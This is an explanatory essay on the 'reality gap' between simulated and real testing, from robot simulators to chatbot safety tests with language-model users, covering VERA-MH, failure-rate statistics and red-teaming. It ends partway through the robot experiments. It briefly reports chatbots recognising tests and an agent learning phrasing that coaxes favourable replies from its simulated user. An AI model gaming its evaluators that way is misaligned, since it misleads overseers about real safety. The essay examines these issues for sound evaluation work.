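# The reality gap in robotics and in chatbot safety tests with simulated users

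## What is simulated, and what it means to overstate safety

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated environment and the real one it represents. The term comes from robotics, where engineers train and test robots in computer simulations of the physical world before risking hardware. A robot that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor. Similarly, chatbot developers now test their systems before release by having a language model play the user, collecting hundreds or thousands of conversations, and counting how many go wrong.

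Spring Health, which connects people with therapists, has a chatbot that helps clients prepare for a first session. Mathew writes in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the chatbot first scored 76 out of 100 on VERA-MH, a suicide-risk test that uses simulated users rather than people in crisis. The company then changed what the chatbot does in the seconds between detecting a risk and handing the person to a clinician, and the score rose to 82.

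The version that scored 82 may be no safer for people in crisis if the simulated people don't behave like them. A test overstates safety when its failure rate is lower, or its worst case less severe, than in real use. Small errors matter because so many people use these systems. The Decoder reported OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which at 800 million users came to 1.2 million people a week. A one percent failure rate among them would affect 12,000 people.

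### Robot simulators and their faults

A robot simulator is a program that tracks a robot and its surroundings, including positions, speeds, masses and friction. At each step, the robot's control program receives simulated sensor readings and issues a command, and the simulator uses approximate physics to calculate the new positions. Roboticists use the term "policy" for the learned rule that turns observations into actions. Simulation is attractive because one computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time, without anyone getting hurt.

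*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the causes of the gap into four groups. Dynamics covers how the world responds to the robot. Most simulators treat bodies as perfectly rigid, while real limbs bend and vibrate under load, and few simulators include the drop in battery voltage that reduces a motor's torque when the robot pushes hardest. Perception covers what the robot senses. Simulated cameras often lack lens flare, and simulated noise follows a bell curve, while real sensor noise changes with temperature, light and motion. Actuation is the step from command to movement, which most simulators treat as instant even though real motors respond with a delay. System design covers everything around the policy, such as messages lost between components, or virtual walls that engineers set up for the real robot but leave out of the simulation.

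The survey also covers people, under dynamics. Simulators usually reduce them to simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions. This is one of many faults in a robot's simulated environment, but it matters more in a chatbot test because the person is nearly the whole environment.

The survey also separates the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is a property of the simulator. For dynamics, Aljalbout and colleagues write it as

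$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{real}}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

where $s$ is a situation, $a$ an action, $T$ the probabilities of what comes next, and $D$ a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. In words: take the situations and actions that occur in reality, and average the distance between what the simulator predicts and what the world does. The performance gap belongs to a particular policy $\pi$, and compares its expected score $J$ in the two places:

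$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\right|$$

The size of the performance gap does not depend only on how closely the simulator matches reality. A policy trained in a crude simulator can perform almost as well in the real world if it can handle the differences between the two. Domain randomisation aims to achieve this by randomly varying the simulator's settings during training, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. The gap can still be large with a more accurate simulator if the policy has learned to exploit a remaining fault.

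### A simulated safety test, step by step

Chatbot developers build their simulators out of language models. A simulated user is a language model told to play an ordinary person talking to a chatbot, and a simulated attacker is one told to make a chatbot break its safety rules. The judge is the person, rule or language model that decides whether a conversation counts as a failure. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe how these parts fit together in the test their employer, Spring Health, used on its own chatbot.

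A test starts from a scenario and a persona. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots, the persona sets how the simulated user thinks and writes and what they want in the long run, while the scenario sets their short-term goal and their frame of mind going into the conversation. VERA-MH has 100 personas. Clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk, and 10 at no risk, as a control group. The team then randomly chose the other traits (such as age, money worries, isolation and willingness to disclose), had two language models write biographical details and opening lines, and asked clinicians to check the result.

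A language model plays the simulated user, with the persona as its instructions. Early versions didn't sound like people. They wrote grammatical messages several paragraphs long, thanked the chatbot profusely, and sometimes put their state of mind between asterisks. Belli and colleagues now tell the model to match the persona's tone and to leave once the chatbot seems to have nothing more to offer, so many conversations end in apparent frustration. The choice of model also matters, because a model's own safety training can keep it from expressing despair, and the test then can't show how the chatbot responds to despair. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used Gemini-2.5-Flash partly because it seldom broke off the role-play to refuse or to recommend a helpline.

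The chatbot answers each message, for up to 30 turns. Each persona has two conversations, for 200 in total. VERA-MH uses the chatbot's programming interface and assesses only the text, so pop-ups or hand-overs to a human in the finished product don't affect the result. The chatbot also shouldn't learn that it is in a test. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of companion chatbots, the chatbot is given the character it must play, the dialogue so far and a fixed cue to respond, but not what is being tested. Even so, a capable model may work out from the messages that no real person wrote them. A model's ability to tell that it is being tested rather than used is called test recognition.

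Next the judge, another language model, reads the transcript and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, starting with the most serious kinds of harm. The answers determine the chatbot's ratings on five dimensions, including whether it detected the risk, asked about it, and guided the person to human care. On the same transcripts, agreement between the judge and clinicians was at least 0.77 on a scale that corrects for chance, about as high as agreement among the clinicians. In some other tests, the judge also grades the simulated user. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which uses 20-turn conversations, the judge rates the suicide risk in each of the simulated user's messages, which shows whether there was any risk for the chatbot to detect.

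The last step is to calculate the failure rate, the share of conversations in which the chatbot does something unsafe, which requires deciding what counts as unsafe. VERA-MH yields 20 numbers, four ratings on each of five dimensions, so a reader who wants a single failure rate must pick a cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports results by message instead of by conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.856 on self-harm with simulated users, meaning that about 14 percent of its messages broke policy. The share of conversations with a bad message could also be about 14 percent if those messages were concentrated in a few conversations that went wrong throughout, but it would be 100 percent if every conversation had seven replies and one of them was bad.

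Belli and colleagues considered using human testers who pretend to be users, but rejected the idea as ethically fraught, expensive and impossible to scale. They put the cost of one automated evaluation at around $220. Human testers of this kind are role-playing participants, people who act out a scripted need in a study without having that need. Testing with them also leaves a reality gap, because the person acting suicidal, for example, is being paid to do so and is not suicidal.

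### The simulated person as environment

The parts of a chatbot test line up with those of a robot test fairly well.

| Part | Robot in a simulator | Chatbot with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The robot's control program | The chatbot |
| Environment | Simulated floor, objects and obstacles | The simulated person |
| Starting state | Position of the robot, layout of the room | Persona and scenario |
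| Observation | Camera images, joint angles | The person's messages |
| Action | Motor command | The chatbot's reply |
| Dynamics | How bodies move and collide | How the person reacts and what they write next |
| Score | Reward or task success | The judge's rating |

On this reading, the formula for the dynamics gap applies directly to chatbot tests, where it gives the average distance, across real conversations, between what the simulated user would write next and what the person would. Perception is also comparable, because a chatbot has no direct access to a person's intentions, only to text, just as a robot has no direct access to the full state of the world, only to sensor readings. The early simulated users in VERA-MH who put their mood between asterisks gave the chatbot information that a real person might well withhold.

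Actuation matters very little unless the chatbot has to do more than write, such as call in a clinician. System design matters a great deal. OpenAI runs its challenging-prompt tests on the model without the finished product's outer safeguards. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the safety instructions on its claude.ai site improved how the model handled harmful requests. A test of the model alone can therefore make the product look less safe than it is.

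The one important difference between the two is how much is simulated. In robot simulation, the robot's body, sensors and motors are simulated along with its surroundings, and only the policy is real, whereas a chatbot test uses the real chatbot, or at least its core, and simulates only the user.

An unrealistic simulated user doesn't necessarily produce a wrong failure rate. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) edited the simulated users' typing style, which is part of the reality gap, while keeping their instructions fixed. Across 144 contexts, the share of failures found changed by only 1.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero.

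### The signed gap

For safety, the direction of an error matters at least as much as its size. Write $F_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for a chatbot's failure rate with simulated users and $F_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for its failure rate in real use. The signed gap is

$$\Delta(\pi) = F_{\text{real}}(\pi) - F_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$$

A positive value means that the test overstated safety. Suppose one chatbot fails in 1 percent of simulated conversations and 3 percent of real ones, and another fails in 3 percent of simulated conversations and 1 percent of real ones. Their signed gaps are +2 and −2 percentage points. The survey's performance gap is an absolute value, so it is 2 for both. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants the simulator to match the world, but someone deciding whether to release a crisis chatbot needs the sign, because overstating safety is dangerous and understating it is mostly a nuisance.

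Published failure rates can give a negative gap, with fewer failures in real use than in tests, even when the two rates aren't comparable. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by the company that employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash failed between 0.4 and 11.27 percent of the time on published sets of suicide and self-harm prompts. In 20,000 real conversations, the study found three mentions of self-injury that triggered no crisis response, or 0.015 percent. But the test prompts concentrated on danger, whereas most real conversations involved none, and the tests ran without the separate classifier that checks for risk in the live product.

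Comparing a VERA-MH result with overall traffic makes the same mistake, because 90 of its 100 personas have some suicide risk and only a small fraction of ordinary users do. A fair signed gap requires the same kind of conversation, the same safeguards and the same judge on both sides. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for customer service by replacing the simulated customers with real people and keeping the tasks, chatbot and scoring the same, so any change in the score comes from the user.

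### Ordinary users and attackers

The failure rate with ordinary users is an average over the people who happen to use the system, whereas attackers search for ways to make it fail. Red teaming imitates that search by deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Its usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed. Choosing between attempts and goals makes a large difference. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63 percent chance of reaching the goal. In the jailbreak tests of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model therefore gets credit only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts.

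A test can overstate safety because its simulated users are, on average, easier to deal with than people, or because its simulated attackers miss a single approach that a clever human would have found.

Many tests don't clearly separate simulating ordinary users from simulating attackers. *CompanionSafe* has a simulated user press the chatbot towards a chosen kind of failure, and reports the share of whole dialogues judged unsafe, which it calls the attack success rate. OpenAI describes the simulated users in its mental-health tests as "realistic, yet adversarial". Such pressure may have less effect than expected. In *ImpactBench*, adversarial guidance to the simulated user raised the share of failures found from 35.9 to 39.8 percent, with a confidence interval for the change from −3.7 to +12 points. A failure rate measured with simulated users told to press the chatbot is weak evidence of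 how often ordinary people will meet a failure, and it doesn't set an upper limit on what a determined attacker could do.

### What a simulated result can support

A simulated test might support the claim that a failure exists, that one system is safer than another, or that failures will occur at a certain rate. These claims need quite different evidence.

One transcript is enough to show that a chatbot can produce a harmful reply, though it leaves open whether a person would ever write the messages that led to it and whether an outer safeguard would have stopped it. A test with no failures proves much less. If a chatbot passed all 200 VERA-MH conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, even if the conversations were independent and the simulated users were perfect copies of people. Larger tests lower this limit, but they do not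 change the signed gap. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions to look for misleading behaviour in Claude, and a test of that size with no failures would bring the limit below 0.1 percent.

Comparing systems is more forgiving, because part of the error can cancel. For chatbots A and B,

$$F_{\text{real}}(A) - F_{\text{real}}(B) = \left[F_{\text{sim}}(A) - F_{\text{sim}}(B)\right] + \left[\Delta(A) - \Delta(B)\right]$$

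Suppose chatbot A fails in 2 percent of simulated conversations and chatbot B in 5 percent. If both failure rates are 4 points higher with real users, A still fails less often, but if only A's rate rises, B fails less often. Researchers check for this by measuring rank agreement, which is how closely the order of competing systems in simulation matches their order in reality. A ranking is especially worrying when one chatbot's makers have adjusted it to the test and its rivals have not been adjusted. Mathew reports that Spring Health's chatbot outperformed general-purpose ones on VERA-MH, and that comparison is open to this doubt.

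A claim about how often failures will occur has the strictest requirements, because the signed gap itself must be small and the mix of simulated users must match the mix of real ones. Where researchers have results from both people and simulated users, they can compute a calibration error, which is the absolute difference between the two success rates, averaged across groups of tasks. Like the performance gap, it doesn't show whether success rates were higher with simulated users or with people.

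OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1 (2025) describes its pre-release tests as closer to a "worst case" and leaves the prevalence of risks to be measured in live use, so its simulated-user scores are not offered as forecasts. The GPT-5.6 card compares models using two methods. With simulated users, 18 percent of GPT-5.5's messages on mental health broke policy, against 0.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also had the new model rewrite the final reply in real ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that unacceptable mental-health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. Both methods favour the newer model, but the improvement is roughly twentyfold with simulated users and roughly 40 percent with real conversations. For GPT-5.5, the two failure rates differ by a factor of about 600.

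## Theory: when results from a simulator run too high

GPT-5.5 looked worse with simulated users than in real conversations. But theory from robotics gives a reason to expect simulated scores to be too high once developers use a simulator to improve a system or choose between versions. When a version has the highest simulated score, some of that score usually comes from luck or from faults in the simulator.

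### The simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the effect of luck for robot policies trained with domain randomisation. Let $\theta$ be the numbers that define a policy, and $\xi$ the settings of one simulated world, such as its masses and friction. The policy's score in that world is $J(\theta,\xi)$. The engineer wants a high average over all the worlds that might turn out to be the real one, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[J(\theta,\xi)]$, but can only run a sample of $n$ worlds:

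$$\hat J_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\xi_i)$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this sampled score is right on average. That stops being true when the engineer picks the policy with the highest sampled score. Call the truly best policy $\theta^*$. Whichever worlds the engineer happens to draw, the highest sampled score is at least as high as the sampled score of $\theta^*$, because $\theta^*$ is one of the candidates:

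$$\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\;\ge\;\hat J_n(\theta^*)$$

Averaging both sides over all possible draws keeps the inequality, and the right-hand side averages to the true score of $\theta^*$. So

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta}\hat J_n(\theta)\right]\;\ge\;\max_{\theta}J(\theta)$$

The difference between the two sides is the simulation optimisation bias. It is zero only if $\theta^*$ has the highest score, or ties for it, in essentially every draw. The engineer's disappointment is usually larger than this bias, because the policy with the highest score on the sample often has a lower true score than $\theta^*$.

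The bias never grows as the engineer samples more worlds, and it normally shrinks, because the best-scoring policy has to suit more of them at once. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus and adjusts the spring to fly as low as possible. With 30 sampled planets, the bias in height is still about 0.9 metres.

The same thing happens with chatbots. Suppose a company has ten versions of a chatbot, each of which would pass 90 percent of conversations in the long run, and scores each version on 100 simulated conversations. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/100}$, or 3 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score will average about $90+1.54\times3=94.6$ percent. If the company picks the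 version with the best score, it will report, on average, a failure rate of about 5.4 percent for a chatbot that fails 10 percent of the time, even if its simulated users behave exactly like real people.

With a hundred versions instead of ten, the best score would average about 97.5 percent. The inflation is smaller if every version faces the same scenarios, because the versions then share some of their luck. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation for ten versions falls from 4.6 points to about 3.3. It also falls if the versions differ a lot in quality, because luck then seldom determines which one scores highest.

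*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this inflation in public rankings of language models. The researchers split the tasks of each of 14 benchmarks in half at random, picked the leader on one half, and scored it again on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, the leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. This is more than the inflation in the full rankings, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about 1.4.

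One of the benchmarks, Tau2 Airline, has models serve simulated airline customers. It has only 50 tasks, and five of the seven models scored too close together to separate. Correcting for selection lowered the leader's score from 69.00 to 65.93 percent. On Tau2 Telecom, where one model was clearly ahead, the correction was only 0.18 points. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks. For a developer with one winner to report, it is less work to score that winner again on new conversations. In the example of the ten chatbots, the winner's second score would average 90 percent.

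### Faults that a fresh test doesn't remove

A fresh test removes luck, but it doesn't remove faults in the simulator. For version $i$ of a chatbot, write the simulated pass rate as

$$\hat S_i = R_i+\Delta_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $R_i$ is the pass rate in real use, $\Delta_i$ is the signed gap (the real failure rate minus the simulated one), and $\varepsilon_i$ is luck. A developer who picks the highest $\hat S_i$ favours versions that are good, versions that were lucky, and versions whose safety the simulator overstates. New conversations in the same simulator change $\varepsilon_i$ and leave $\Delta_i$ as it was.

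Suppose again that ten versions all pass 90 percent of real conversations. This time the company runs so many simulated conversations that luck no longer matters, but the versions' signed gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The winner's simulated score again averages 94.6 percent, and running more simulations will not lower it. So a simulator can be right on average across chatbots and still overstate the safety of the one a developer picks with it.

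Training makes this worse, because an optimiser tries many slightly different policies and moves towards whatever raises the score, such as sliding along a simulated wall. Muratore and colleagues trained some policies in a single simulated world, where they learned to balance a ball on a plate or a pole on a cart. On the real machines, these policies failed in all but two of the ball trials and in every pole trial. The formula for the simulation optimisation bias covers only part of this problem. It treats the sampled worlds as draws from a distribution that also contains the real one, so it doesn't account for a fault that every sampled world shares, and sampling more worlds doesn't help.

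Simulated users have faults of this kind too. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) gives the example of a simulated user who agrees with the chatbot's mistakes. A chatbot in training can learn to win such a user's approval without doing the task.

An experiment in *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to carry out tasks such as retail orders, shows how the problem can stay hidden. The researchers trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a simulated user played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In one run, the simulated user's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, was 0.1, so its replies were very predictable. In the other run it was 1.0, and the replies varied more.

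The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training, and its test scores stayed high when DeepSeek played the user. When GPT-4.1 played the user, this agent's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, a decline that more test conversations with DeepSeek would not have revealed. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the first agent.

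The researchers attribute this to the agent having learned phrasing that drew hints or favourable replies out of DeepSeek. The scores alone don't prove that, since an agent trained with only one narrow kind of user might do badly with others even if it hadn't exploited anything. GPT-4.1 is also a simulated user, so the experiment shows that the agent over-specialised to one simulator but doesn't measure the gap between simulated users and real people.

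This upward bias doesn't apply to a chatbot that nobody trained or chose using the simulator. With only one candidate, nobody is picking the highest score, so luck averages out, and the simulator's score can be higher or lower than the score with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found errors in both directions when it compared simulated users with people in the United States. The simulated users underestimated the success of AI agents on the hardest tasks, where the agents succeeded with 30.8 percent of people, and overestimated it on moderately hard tasks, where they succeeded with 39.0 percent. A hospital that runs a private test once on a chatbot it bought has no particular reason to expect an inflated score, but a developer who reruns the same test after every change does.

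### When training in simulation carries over

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when a policy trained only in simulation is guaranteed to do well in reality. In their model, the simulator is a set of $M$ possible worlds. At the start of each episode, domain randomisation draws one of them at random without telling the policy which, and training produces the policy with the best average score across the set. Chen and colleagues measure the result by how much reward this policy loses, in the real world, against the best possible policy for that world:

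$$\text{Gap}(\pi)=V^{*}_{\text{real}}-V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}$$

Here $V$ is the total reward over an episode of $H$ steps, and the worst possible loss is $H$.

The guarantees require three conditions. The real world must be one of the simulated ones. Mistakes must be recoverable, meaning that from any situation, some policy can reach any other situation within an expected $D$ steps. The policy must also have memory, so that its actions can depend on everything observed so far in the episode.

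Memory matters because a good policy uses its first steps to find out which world it is in. If the worlds are well separated, any two give clearly different results for some action in some situation. A policy can then try those actions, rule out the worlds that don't fit, and act optimally from then on. The trained policy may not work this way, but Chen and colleagues show that it can't be much worse than one that does. If some policy loses at most $C$ in every world, the policy with the best average over the $M$ worlds loses at most $C$ on average. Even if all of that loss falls in one world, the loss there is at most $MC$.

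How the guaranteed loss grows with the length of the episode depends on the set of worlds:

| Simulated worlds | Mistakes recoverable? | Growth of the bound with episode length $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Finite number, well separated | Yes | Cube of the logarithm of $H$ |
| Finite number, may be hard to tell apart | Yes | About the square root of $H$ |
| Some sets with irreversible mistakes | No | In proportion to $H$ |

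Under the square-root bound, an episode a hundred times longer has roughly ten times the total loss, so the loss per step falls to a tenth. If the total loss grew in proportion to $H$, the loss per step would stay the same. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, later tightened the bound for well-separated worlds from the cubed logarithm of $H$ to a single logarithm. For infinite sets of worlds, such as one for every possible value of friction, Chen and colleagues add a smoothness condition, which requires worlds close to the real one to give the policy similar scores. The simulator must also have a reasonable chance of drawing one of these nearby worlds, and the main part of the bound is inversely proportional to that chance.

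These bounds apply to how well the trained policy does in reality, not to how accurate its simulated score is. Suppose a chatbot trains with 100 simulated users. It passes 95 percent of conversations with 99 of them and 60 percent with the last, who is so difficult that no chatbot could do better. If real users all resemble the difficult one, the gap in Chen and colleagues' sense is zero, because the chatbot does as well as any chatbot could. Yet its average simulated score is nearly 95 percent, while its real pass rate is 60 percent. Domain randomisation can therefore succeed as a training method and still produce a score that overstates safety by about 35 points.

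### The same conditions with people

The condition that reality lies inside the simulated set is hard to meet when simulating robots and harder when simulating people. An engineer can list the physical quantities that affect a robot arm and choose a generous range for each, but nobody has such a list for a person in distress. Varying age, money worries and tone produces many personas, but one language model plays them all, and patterns common to all its output don't vary. Zhou and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers, and found that the models' feedback was uniformly positive where people expressed dissatisfaction.

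Fickinger and colleagues study a version of domain randomisation that first fits the range of simulated worlds to recordings from the real system. If one of the simulated worlds matches the real system and the recordings are informative enough, the fit converges on the true settings as data accumulates. If none of them matches, the fit converges on the simulated worlds that explain the recordings best. By analogy, fitting personas to a large archive of real chats would improve the mix of personas but wouldn't add kinds of behaviour that the underlying model can't produce.

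Recoverability is a reasonable assumption for many robot tasks. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mechanical arm, which can return to an earlier position in a fixed time. But a chatbot can't take back instructions for making a poison once someone has read them, and a suicidal person who closes the chat after a cold reply may not come back. Suppose two simulated users open with the same question about medication doses, one out of curiosity and the other intending to overdose. If the chatbot answers in full, the user's intent may become clear only after the harm is done.

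A chatbot can gather information through harmless actions, for example by asking directly whether the person is thinking of suicide, as a clinician would. Recoverability matters less in conversations where such a question works. However, Chen and colleagues' theorems don't cover that case, and the person may not answer truthfully.

Chatbots meet the memory condition within a conversation, because they normally read the whole transcript before each reply. When a user's state worsens over weeks of separate chats, whether the chatbot meets the condition depends on what the product stores.

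Small separation is a bigger difficulty. The bound for well-separated worlds has the fourth power of the separation in its denominator, so halving the difference between two kinds of user makes the bound at least sixteen times larger. That difference can be small. For example, a person who hides suicidal thoughts writes much the same messages as a person who has none.

Even if people met every condition, the bounds would be too loose for ordinary chatbot tests. With VERA-MH's 100 personas and 30 turns, the square-root bound exceeds 15,000 units of reward, leaving out its unspecified constant, while a policy can lose at most 30 units in 30 steps. The theorems are useful here mainly for the conditions they identify, and evidence that chatbots trained or tested in simulation do well with people has to come from experiments.

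### Average risk and the worst case

A failure rate depends on which situations arise as well as on what the chatbot does in them. Write $p(x)$ for the frequency of situation $x$ and $f(x)$ for the chance that the chatbot fails in it. Then

$$F=\sum_x p(x)\,f(x)$$

This holds for simulated and real conversations alike, so the signed gap splits into two parts:

$$F_{\text{real}}-F_{\text{sim}}=\sum_x\left[p_{\text{real}}(x)-p_{\text{sim}}(x)\right]f_{\text{sim}}(x)+\sum_x p_{\text{real}}(x)\left[f_{\text{real}}(x)-f_{\text{sim}}(x)\right]$$

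The first sum is the error from the wrong mix of situations, and the second is the error from simulated users who behave differently from real people in the same situation.

Safety tests deliberately focus on hard cases, which makes the first sum strongly negative. The figures below are invented, but their pattern resembles that of a crisis test.

| Situation | Share of real conversations | Share of test | Chance of failure |
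|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 99% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Open crisis | 0.99% | 90% | 5% |
| Crisis hidden behind an ordinary question | 0.01% | 0% | 80% |

The failure rate in the test is 4.5 percent. The real rate is about 0.067 percent, or 674 failures per million conversations, so the test overstates the average risk 67-fold. But it understates the worst-case risk, because it leaves out people who hide their crisis. The chatbot fails four times out of five with them, while the highest chance of failure in any situation the test covers is 5 percent.

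Reweighting the test results by real frequencies would correct most of the error in the average, giving 594 failures per million against a true rate of 674. It can't recover the other 80, which come from hidden crises, because the test didn't include any.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same kind of reweighting on a chatbot's replies. They build a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sample replies from it, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it:

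$$P(\text{harm})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y)\right]$$

where $p(y)$ and $q(y)$ are the probabilities of reply $y$ under the original and unsafe models, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. The unsafe model produces harmful replies often, so the estimate needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition. The method requires that the unsafe model could write anything the original could, which is the condition that the test in the table violates for situations. It also requires both probabilities, and for language models a computer can calculate them. For people, a developer can only estimate how often each situation arises, usually from records of real use.

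The chance of failure can also vary greatly within what looks like one situation. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In *ImpactBench*, changes of typing style moved the share of failures found by only 1.2 points. Both results can be true, because rewording may raise the risk for some queries and lower it for others, which would leave the average nearly unchanged even if the worst case changes a lot.

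*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes worst-query risk, the highest chance of failure for any single query in a set, from aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure when each query runs once. A chatbot that fails one time in a thousand on every query has the same average failure rate as one that always fails on one query in a thousand and never on the rest. The two also have the same aggregate risk over a day of random queries. But anyone who finds a query that the second chatbot fails on can make it fail as often as they like.

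### Why a failed attack search proves little

Attackers look for that query. A single input that works proves that the tested system has a weakness, whether a person or a program wrote it. Real attackers can copy a prompt that a simulated attacker discovered, as long as they have the same access to the system. Some tests don't meet this condition. For instance, they write the first words of the chatbot's reply, which many products don't allow.

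A failed search is much weaker evidence, because it covers only the inputs that the attacker tried. If $A$ is the set of inputs that a simulated attacker can produce, and people can produce those and others, then

$$\max_{x\in A}f(x)\;\le\;\max_{x\in \text{all}}f(x)$$

The simulation optimisation bias also comes from taking a maximum, and it also overstates safety. It arises when developers search for the highest safety score and find one that is too high. Here, attackers search for the worst failure and find one that is too mild.

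If one in 10,000 of a simulated attacker's attempts would succeed, a thousand attempts would all fail about 90 percent of the time. If the weakness depends on something the simulated attacker never does, such as switching to a language it seldom writes, the search will miss it however long it runs.

Even repeating the same inputs can change a safety test's result, because a chatbot's replies vary. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B looked fairly safe with one reply per request, answering 1.6 percent of them harmfully. After 10,000 replies per request, it had answered 74.0 percent harmfully at least once. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 1.6 to 63.9 percent.

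Those totals depend heavily on the accuracy of the language model that judged the replies. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63 percent of requests as having at least one harmful answer. The results for Olmo-3-7B suggest that this judge made such errors less often, since the same procedure flagged only 17.9 percent of requests. If its error rate was similar for every model, false alarms could explain only a modest part of Llama's figure.

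### What a test with no failures can rule out

Now suppose that the simulator is perfect, that it draws situations exactly as often as they occur in real use, and that nobody has tuned the chatbot on it. A finite test still can't show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ conversations is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

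$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no failures in 10,000 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 in a million. A service with a million conversations a day could have 300 failures daily and still have a reasonable chance of passing that test. To bring the bound down to one in a million, a developer would need about three million conversations without a failure. At VERA-MH's price per conversation, that test would cost about $3.3 million. Even at a failure rate of one in a million, the service would average one failure a day.

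Conversations in a simulated test are often not independent, which weakens the bound. If 10,000 conversations come from 100 personas, 100 each, and failure depends mostly on the persona, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than 10,000. With 100 independent cases and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 percent.

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by measuring each query's chance of failure instead of recording a single pass or fail. A query that has never produced a harmful reply can still have a measurable probability of doing so. They use the ten highest probabilities in the test to estimate how the maximum rises with the number of queries, then extend that trend to a larger number. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their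 tests of worst-query risk, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model.

The forecasts assume that queries in the test and in real use come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both the small sample and the large one. The method's accuracy there is evidence that it can predict the results of another 90,000 queries from Claude, but human attackers may write queries that Claude would not.

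## Robot experiments that measure the gap

Roboticists can measure a simulator's errors directly by running the same policies in simulation and on a real robot and comparing the scores. The task, the starting positions and the rule for counting a success must also match, so that any consistent difference in the scores comes from the simulator. This paired design suits robots because an engineer can return a robot to the same starting point for every policy. A paired chatbot study can match the tasks more easily than the people, because someone who has already talked through a problem with one chatbot can't start afresh with the next.

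### Nine navigation models in a scanned room

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, predicts how well a robot navigates a real room. They placed tall cardboard obstacles in a lab of 6.5 by 10 metres, in three arrangements of increasing difficulty, and made a 3D scan of each to use as a room in Habitat. A small wheeled robot then drove around the real room and a simulated copy drove around the scanned one, with the same control code, starting points and goals.

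The team tested nine navigation models, trained in simulation with different sensors and training settings. Each model made each of five trips three times in every arrangement, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The real runs took 40.5 hours with a person watching, and the simulated runs took less than a minute.

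Under the settings of a 2019 public competition, nearly every model succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was 0.603 for a score that combines success with the directness of the route. On that score, the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

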